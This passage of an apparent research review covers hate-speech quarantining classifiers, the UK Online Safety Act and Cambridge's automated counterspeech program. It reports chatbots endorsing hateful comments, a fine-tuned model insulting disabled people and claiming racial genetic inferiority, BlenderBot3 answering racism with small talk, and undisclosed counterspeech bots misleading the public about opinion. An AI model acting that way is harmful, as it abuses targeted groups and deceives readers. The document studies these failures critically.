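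This mistake would affect users, because the university suggested that they could set the system like a sensitivity dial. Someone who set it to hold only posts scoring above 0.9, hoping to avoid the worst abuse, would avoid only the most obvious abuse, and the veiled threat would get through. Deleting a post unseen is also a problem if it contains a threat, since the target may need to know about it and call the police.

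There is now good evidence that a high score often does not even mean that a post is hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined the 0.5 per cent of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest for hate. On average, 38 per cent of these were merely offensive, meaning they used profane or aggressive language but did not attack a protected group. To measure severity, developers would have to ask people to rate how harmful each training example is and train a separate score on those ratings.

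### How many harmless posts would it hold?

Ullmann and Tomalin acknowledged that the classifiers of their day were weak, and proposed adopting quarantining once classifiers improved. They cited a 2017 system by Thomas Davidson and colleagues that sorted tweets into hateful, merely offensive and neither. It recognised 91 per cent of the offensive tweets but only 60 per cent of the hateful ones, and Ullmann and Tomalin called the second figure only slightly better than chance. That is too harsh, because tossing a coin would find half the hateful tweets but also flag half of all the others.

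The University of Cambridge's *Online hate speech could be contained like a computer virus, say researchers* (December 2019) reported that Tomalin's laboratory had raised accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent. The two figures may measure different things. Davidson's 60 per cent is recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system found. Accuracy normally means the share of all posts that a system classifies correctly, so if 1 per cent of posts are hateful, a program that flags nothing is 99 per cent accurate.

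Neither figure measures how many harmless posts the filter holds, which matters most for quarantining. In an invented example, 10,000 of a million posts (1 per cent) are hateful, and a filter catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Posts | Held by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 57,500 |

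Only 14 per cent of the held posts are hateful, and another 2,000 hateful posts get through. At least half of the held posts would be hateful only if the filter flagged no more than about 0.8 per cent of harmless posts.

Classifiers look much better on datasets that researchers assembled for testing. Bethencourt and colleagues cite BiCapsHate, a 2024 system with a success rate of up to 94 per cent on test data with about as many hateful posts as harmless ones. Results also depend heavily on the dataset. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), the accuracy of the model gpt-oss-20b ranged from 76 per cent on one dataset to 93 per cent on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, where the hate is explicit.

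Tonneau and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and trained native speakers labelled them. On average across eight languages, only 0.29 per cent were hateful, so the invented example above makes the filter look better than it would be in practice. They tested open-source classifiers, the commercial Perspective API and GPT-5.1. No classifier found most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1 caught a high proportion of the hateful tweets, but most of what it flagged was not hateful.

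GPT-5.1 received each tweet on its own, and newer models given more context may do better. Ullmann had suggested using people's profiles and posting histories as context, but the system might then quarantine one person's joke and publish the same joke from someone else. Better software would still be limited because the human labellers agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful.

The best classifiers were more useful for ranking. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent of tweets they scored highest. A platform that quarantined that 3.2 per cent would hold 32,000 of every million tweets, of which roughly 1,450, or less than 5 per cent, would be hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a typical user sees one hateful tweet every two days, which implies that the user reads about 170 tweets a day. That user would get five or six alerts a day, but only about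 one every four days would be for real hate speech, so most people would probably turn the system off.

A larger share of the filter's alerts would be correct for someone under attack. In another invented example, 300 of the 1,000 comments under a video are hateful. The same filter, catching 80 per cent of these and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest, would hold 240 hateful comments and 35 harmless ones, so 87 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Tomalin said the system was meant to help people "being inundated with hate", and it could work fairly well for them even with an imperfect classifier. This also supports the elective method, since the people with most to gain could switch it on and everyone else could leave it off.

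Tonneau and colleagues preferred to have paid moderators use the same scores, checking the highest-ranked posts soon after they appear. They estimated that preventing 80 per cent of exposure to English-language hate speech on Twitter would cost about 1.3 per cent of the company's annual revenue. Their audit supports Ullmann and Tomalin's complaint about existing moderation, since 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. But if a platform can afford to have its own staff read the abuse, it is hard to see why the victims should have to screen it themselves.

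### Is a delay still censorship?

The University of Cambridge advertised quarantining as a way to control exposure to hate "without resorting to censorship", and Tomalin said it would not stop people posting what they liked. The paper, however, describes quarantining as a form of "potentially temporary" censorship.

The charge of censorship is weak for a private message, because nobody has a right to make another person read something. It is stronger for a public comment, because a recipient who refuses to release the comment stops everyone else from reading it. If a resident swears while accusing a councillor of corruption, and the classifier mistakes the swearing for hate speech, the councillor can keep the accusation from appearing. Even if the councillor releases it, a delay of two days could take it past an election. Ullmann and Tomalin wrote that posts would wait for a "finite period",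 but did not say how long, or what would happen if the recipient never answered.

They defended the arrangement with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between positive and negative liberty, arguing that senders keep the positive liberty to write what they wish and recipients gain the negative liberty to decide what they receive. This doesn't quite work, because Berlin's negative liberty is freedom from interference by others, and a platform that holds back a post interferes with its sender. The elective method could avoid most of the problem if the platform published every post immediately and hid it only from people who had asked for protection.

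### The prototype and the Online Safety Act

The team aimed to have a prototype ready in early 2020. There appears to be no published report that they finished it or tested it with users, so it is unclear how people would respond to the alerts or whether the Hate O'Meter would help them.

Other groups have worked on similar tools. LMU Munich's *Welcome to Respond2Hate* describes a customisable browser extension under development, and *Reducing exposure to hateful speech online* reports a proof-of-concept Google Chrome extension that combined a word blocker with a cloud-based model. An extension changes only what its own user sees, so one person cannot use it to block what others read.

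British law now includes something close to the elective method, although there is no evidence that the idea came from the Cambridge project. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest platforms to offer adults features that reduce their chance of seeing certain kinds of content, including abuse and hate, or alert them to it. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, platforms must also let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity, which could help against anonymous abuse.

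These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, named eleven services that will have to comply, including TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube, in its *Register of categorised services*. It also opened a consultation on a draft code of practice, running until 2 October, in *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026). The draft would let users exclude such content from their feeds or cover it with an alert or a blur, according to LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026). The controls become compulsory only once the code is final, which Ofcom has promised by mid-2027, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*.

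Unlike the Cambridge proposal, the Act gives the recipient of a post no power to stop others from reading it. It also leaves detection to the platforms, which under the draft code would decide for themselves what counts as abuse or hate, as the law firm Wiggin (2026) explains. If their classifiers perform like those that Tonneau and colleagues tested, people who switch on the controls will also lose a good deal of harmless material.

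Platforms still rely on complaints. In October 2026, X sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles user complaints about suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

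## How machines should reply: automated counterspeech and empathy

Counterspeech means answering a hateful post instead of removing it. Anyone with an account can do it, whereas quarantining works only if a platform agrees to build it. If somebody posts that Muslims have no place in Europe, a counterspeaker might reply with a fact, a joke or a question about how the poster would feel in a Muslim's position.

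Counterspeech overlaps with fact-checking but covers more, because much hate speech contains no checkable claim. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, point out that answering a slur with "That's not true" fails to address what is wrong with it. A slur does its damage by treating someone as inferior, even if everything else in the sentence is accurate.

Ullmann explained the project's interest in counterspeech in an interview with CRASSH. The team had explored several remedies, including quarantining, but the most appealing were always those that "users can easily deploy themselves". That is a good reason to study counterspeech, though it is in some tension with the team's next step, building a program that writes the replies for users.

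### The 2021 workshop and the book

The team held an online workshop on the subject on 29 September 2021. The organisers doubted that deletion was the best way to deal with hate speech. They also noted that Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were reporting more verbal abuse of their voice assistants, and asked how an assistant should answer it (Cambridge Language Sciences, 2021). The four main speakers were Amalia Álvarez-Benjumea of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, Christos Christodoulopoulos of Amazon Alexa AI, the philosopher Lynne Tirrell, and Cathy Buerger of the Dangerous Speech Project, which had been among the first to study online counterspeech.

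Buerger and several of the workshop's discussants later contributed to *Counterspeech*, edited by Ullmann and Tomalin (2024), which is free to read online. Its eight chapters are by linguists, philosophers, lawyers, engineers and others. The two most important questions for automation are whom a reply is meant to influence and who should write it.

Babak Bahador's chapter deals with the audience. According to the summary from George Washington University, Bahador separates hate groups, violent extremists, vulnerable people and the general public, and describes five ways in which counterspeech might affect them:

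- Reframing uses empathy to make readers see the people under attack as human again.
- Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that hateful speakers feel when someone exposes their contradictions.
- The spiral of silence sets in when they stop posting for fear of being isolated.
- Two-step flow means reaching an audience through somebody it already trusts.
- Herding occurs when vulnerable readers adopt the anti-hate view because it dominates the discussion.

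Caponetto and Cepollaro wrote the chapter that deals most fully with who should reply. In their main example, John sees Sarah in a large SUV and says that she'll no doubt have her husband park it. His friend Arthur could reply "I don't think so", but that would leave the insult unchallenged, since he might mean that Sarah drives well for a woman. He could instead ask whether John assumes that she can't park because she's a woman. Philosophers call this blocking, because it stops an unspoken prejudice from being treated as something everyone accepts.

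Arthur could also pretend to misunderstand, and agree that Sarah should give her husband parking lessons since he's so bad at it. Caponetto and Cepollaro call this bending. Its advantage is that John can play along without admitting to anything.

The right choice depends on the speaker's position. Blocking suits a politician whose opponent has insinuated something racist in a debate. For other people it can be dangerous. A woman who objects to sexism is more likely than a man to be dismissed as humourless, and a black man who confronts a racist risks violence. Blocking also repeats the stereotype, which may strengthen it in listeners' minds. For governments, Caponetto and Cepollaro favour campaigns that affirm equality in advance, without repeating the prejudice.

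Jacob Mchangama and Natalie Alkiviadou make a legal case for counterspeech. According to the summary from The Future of Free Speech, they argue that governments threaten companies with steep fines to make them remove hate speech quickly, that this harms free expression, including that of minorities, and that counter-narratives deserve systematic support instead. The publisher makes a stronger claim in its description of the book, calling counterspeech potentially "much more powerful" than blocking and censorship. Researchers would have to compare the two directly to show this, and most of the evidence concerns counterspeech alone.

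### Does counterspeech change anyone's behaviour?

Counterspeech seldom converts the person who posted the hate. Darwin College's *Darwin and Conflict* gives the example of Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church after discussions on Twitter made her question her family's ideology, but it describes such efforts as laborious and only occasionally successful. Most counterspeakers aren't trying to convert the poster. *Why They Do It*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, found that almost all of them want to reach the people reading along.

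The best evidence that counterspeech affects hateful users comes from a 2021 experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, which *Automating Counterspeech in Dialogue Systems* (Weisz, 2022) summarises. Replies that appealed to empathy led the writers of racist and xenophobic posts to delete more of them and write fewer afterwards than a control group did.

Garland and colleagues studied bystanders and the general tone of debate in 180,000 political conversations from four years of German Twitter. More counterspeech was associated with less hate speech and with more counterspeech later. This correlation could partly run the other way, since people may find it easier to speak up where there is less hate. Earlier findings that Garland and Mirta Galesic presented through the Santa Fe Institute suggested that organised groups are more effective at counterspeech than individuals acting alone.

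In a 2018 experiment by Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter, people used less hateful language after seeing a discussion from which earlier hate speech had been "moderately censored". Darwin College also cites this experiment as evidence that counterspeech spreads by example, although the result is evidence for moderation.

Chung and colleagues, in *Counterspeech Impact*, reviewed the research up to 2024 and found inconsistent results, many of them from small samples and short experiments. They also found that researchers use basic terms inconsistently, which makes their findings hard to combine. It is reasonable to conclude that some replies help in some settings, but that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

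### How the Cambridge system worked

Shane Weisz, a master's student whom Tomalin supervised, built the project's counterspeech program in 2022. Tomalin called it AutoCounterspeech. Weisz started with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot with 345 million weights, which had learned to converse from 147 million Reddit conversations. He then fine-tuned it, the same technique that the project had used on its translation system, with pairs consisting of a hateful comment and a suitable reply. For a comment h and a reply made up of the word-pieces c₁, c₂, … cₙ, training adjusts the weights to maximise

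log p(c | h) = Σ log p(cᵢ | h, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The language model predicts the next word as usual, with the hateful comment as the opening text. To answer a new comment, the program keeps the ten most probable partial replies at each step, extends them, and outputs the best one. Weisz set a minimum length of 20 word-pieces because this method otherwise tends to produce very short replies.

The training pairs came from two collections. MultiCONAN has about 5,000 pairs covering hatred of Jews, Muslims, migrants, women and several other groups. Twenty experts from the charity Stop Hate UK wrote the first pairs, then a language model generated more, which experts corrected. The other collection has 41,648 pairs of hateful posts from the social network Gab and replies by paid online workers. These replies were cheaper to collect but less expert. Weisz trained one version on MultiCONAN only and another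 on the Gab pairs and then MultiCONAN.

For comparison, he used a program by Zhu and Bhat called GPS ("Generate, Prune, Select"). It generated 30,000 candidate replies in advance, discarded the ungrammatical ones, which left 10,491, and picked the closest match for each comment. Such a system can be safer because someone could in principle check every candidate, but it has no suitable reply when a comment attacks a group that none of the candidates mention.

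Weisz tested the programs on 500 comments from MultiCONAN. He made sure that none of them appeared in the training data, a precaution missing from several earlier studies. The last row of the table gives the scores for the experts' own replies.

| System | Fluent (%) | Toxic (%) | BLEU | Similarity in meaning (%) | Variety of word pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 74.9 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 40.6 |
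| DialoGPT, unaltered | 97.0 | 60.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 24.4 |
| Trained on expert pairs | 98.6 | 12.9 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 22.3 |
| Trained on Gab, then expert pairs | 98.8 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 15.0 | 21.7 |
| Expert replies | 95.4 | 9.3 | – | – | 56.8 |

The toxicity score counts agreement with the hateful comment as well as abusive wording, and the unaltered DialoGPT's replies agreed very often. When a comment said that Muslims were not welcome, it replied, "You're right." This is probably because Reddit users tend to answer hateful posts only when they share the view expressed. But the 60 per cent figure is partly a side effect of the minimum reply length. Toxicity jumped once Weisz required replies long enough to fit "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a stock DialoGPT phrase that expressed support for the hateful writer.

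Fine-tuning largely fixed this. The BLEU scores are still far below the 42.7 of the project's translation system, but this is not a serious fault, because a hateful comment has far more good replies than a sentence has good translations. The low variety is a more serious weakness, since the program kept reusing a few formulas.

The program's replies also became argumentative in ordinary Reddit conversations, where nearly 15 per cent of them began with "I don't think it's fair to". When someone said a match had provided the best drama of the World Cup so far, its reply disagreed. Its BLEU score on these conversations fell from 5.88 to 2.68. Weisz suggested trying elastic weight consolidation, which the project had already used to protect its translation system from the same kind of forgetting.

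### What the human judges thought

Weisz then asked 36 people to rate replies to 30 hateful comments on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Each comment had one reply from the best program and one from the experts' collection. A 3 meant that the reply disagreed appropriately but might be generic, and a 4 meant that it was also specific. The program's median rating was 3.38 and the experts' was 3.42, so Weisz described the program's typical reply as almost on a par with the experts'.

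The program does less well in the full ratings, with a mean of 3.15 against the experts' 3.39. Its reply got the lower rating for 18 of the 30 comments. Seven of its replies averaged below 2.5, while none of the experts' did. Weisz wrote that the program was "prone to occasionally producing inappropriate responses", but almost a quarter of its replies were rated this low.

The program's worst reply was to a claim that people with Down's syndrome are a problem because they can't work. It said that many of them could but "just don't want to do it". This contradicted the comment, as the program's training encouraged, but insulted the same people in a new way. The judges gave it 1.89, and gave 4.19 to the expert reply, which said that employers should decide whether a person meets a job's requirements. The program did better than the expert in answering an attack on feminists. Its reply, which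 began "Feminism is about equality, not supremacy", scored 4.14, and the expert's scored 3.22.

Small changes in a comment could produce very different replies. In *Meta's AI chatbot hates Mark Zuckerberg*, published in The Conversation, Tomalin showed the program answering a claim that black people are inferior with "There is no evidence that black people are inferior to whites." When Weisz tested a nearly identical comment that included the word "genetically", the program replied that many white people are genetically inferior to black people, and this reply scored 2.11.

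The expert benchmark was also easier to match than it sounds, because experts produced some of MultiCONAN's replies by correcting a language model's drafts. The study therefore did not strictly compare a machine with people. The judges also disagreed a good deal, with an agreement score of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Above all, they judged how good the replies looked, and the study did not test whether any reply would influence a hateful user or a bystander.

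Tomalin, James Roy and Weisz wrote the book's chapter on automation. In 2022, Weisz pointed out that GPT-3 was about 500 times the size of DialoGPT and might be able to write counterspeech after seeing only a few examples. Models have improved greatly since then, so blunders like the one about Down's syndrome are a poor guide to what a machine would write today. But better writing would not by itself answer the harder objections to automated counterspeech.

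### Should a machine do it?

The first argument for automating counterspeech is that there is too much hate speech for charities to answer more than a small part of it, since a good reply takes time and expertise. The work can also be "lonely and dispiriting", according to Darwin College. A program can reply within seconds at any hour, without exposing a person to the dangers that Caponetto and Cepollaro describe, such as being beaten up or sacked for speaking out.

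bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, warns that AI-generated counterspeech may provoke mistrust or a backlash and may flood online discussions with automated replies. Flooding would be especially damaging because of how counterspeech is supposed to work on bystanders. The spiral of silence and herding both depend on people believing that many others reject the hate. Fifty replies from fifty neighbours are evidence of that. Fifty replies from one program show only that somebody switched it on, and if the program hides what it is, it misleads the public about what people think. The project had begun by worrying about automated Twitter accounts that spread falsehoods, and an undisclosed army of polite bots would have something in common with them.

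The writer's identity seems to matter too, and a program doesn't belong to any of the groups that hate speech targets. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) found that people were generally more satisfied with their own replies, and thought them more effective, when the hate targeted a group they belonged to, although gender was an exception.

Most of these problems shrink if the program only drafts a reply and a person decides whether to edit and post it, as Weisz and Darwin College both recommended. The person can catch bad replies, and the published reply expresses someone's real opinion. This also fits Ullmann's preference for tools that users can deploy themselves. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* offers some encouragement, since people who had used AI writing tools, and those open to using them, found counterspeech less difficult to write. That is only a correlation, and these people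 may be more comfortable writing online. Drafting also saves less work than full automation, because a volunteer still has to read the abuse.

By contrast, a chatbot that receives abuse directly has to respond somehow. The user already knows that it is a machine, so its replies don't create a false impression that many people object. Tomalin tried racist prompts on BlenderBot3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, and found that it changed the subject. In reply to the claim that black people are inferior, it said that it didn't know about that and asked what Tomalin did to relax. Tomalin argued that silence and a refusal to challenge such ideas are a form of complicity.

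As a general rule this is too strong. Caponetto and Cepollaro, drawing on the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini, argue that silence can express disapproval when the other person expects an answer. If John asks his friends for comments on a woman driver and nobody speaks or smiles, he can tell that they disapprove. But BlenderBot3 moved straight on to friendly small talk, which gave the user no sign of disapproval, so Tomalin's criticism of that reply is fair. A brief, clear disagreement would have been better, and Weisz's program showed that even a small model could often produce one.

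### Can a program be empathetic?

Hangartner and colleagues found that appeals to empathy reduced racist posting. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* also found that people rated more empathetic replies as more effective, though the ratings measured impressions rather than the replies' actual effects. Concannon, Tomalin and Roberts examined empathy in dialogue systems more broadly, including perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a system seems to its user.

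Perceived empathy is a useful idea because it separates the effect of a reply from the feelings of whoever, or whatever, produced it. The warm phrase Weisz's program used most often was "They are our brothers and sisters", which it applied to Muslims, Jews and migrants in six of the 30 rated replies. Those six averaged about 3.5, while the expert replies to the same comments averaged 3.3. The program had no feelings about these groups. It used the phrase because similar ones were common in its training data. It also gave one reply word for word to two different comments about migrants, but someone who saw only one of them could not have noticed the repetition.

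It therefore makes sense to call a reply empathetic if it expresses concern for the people under attack or invites the reader to share that concern. The ratings don't support the much larger claim that the program itself has empathy. The distinction would matter most to a person who has just been abused. A kind reply from a stranger shows that somebody saw the abuse and took their side, which an automatic reply with the same words doesn't show.
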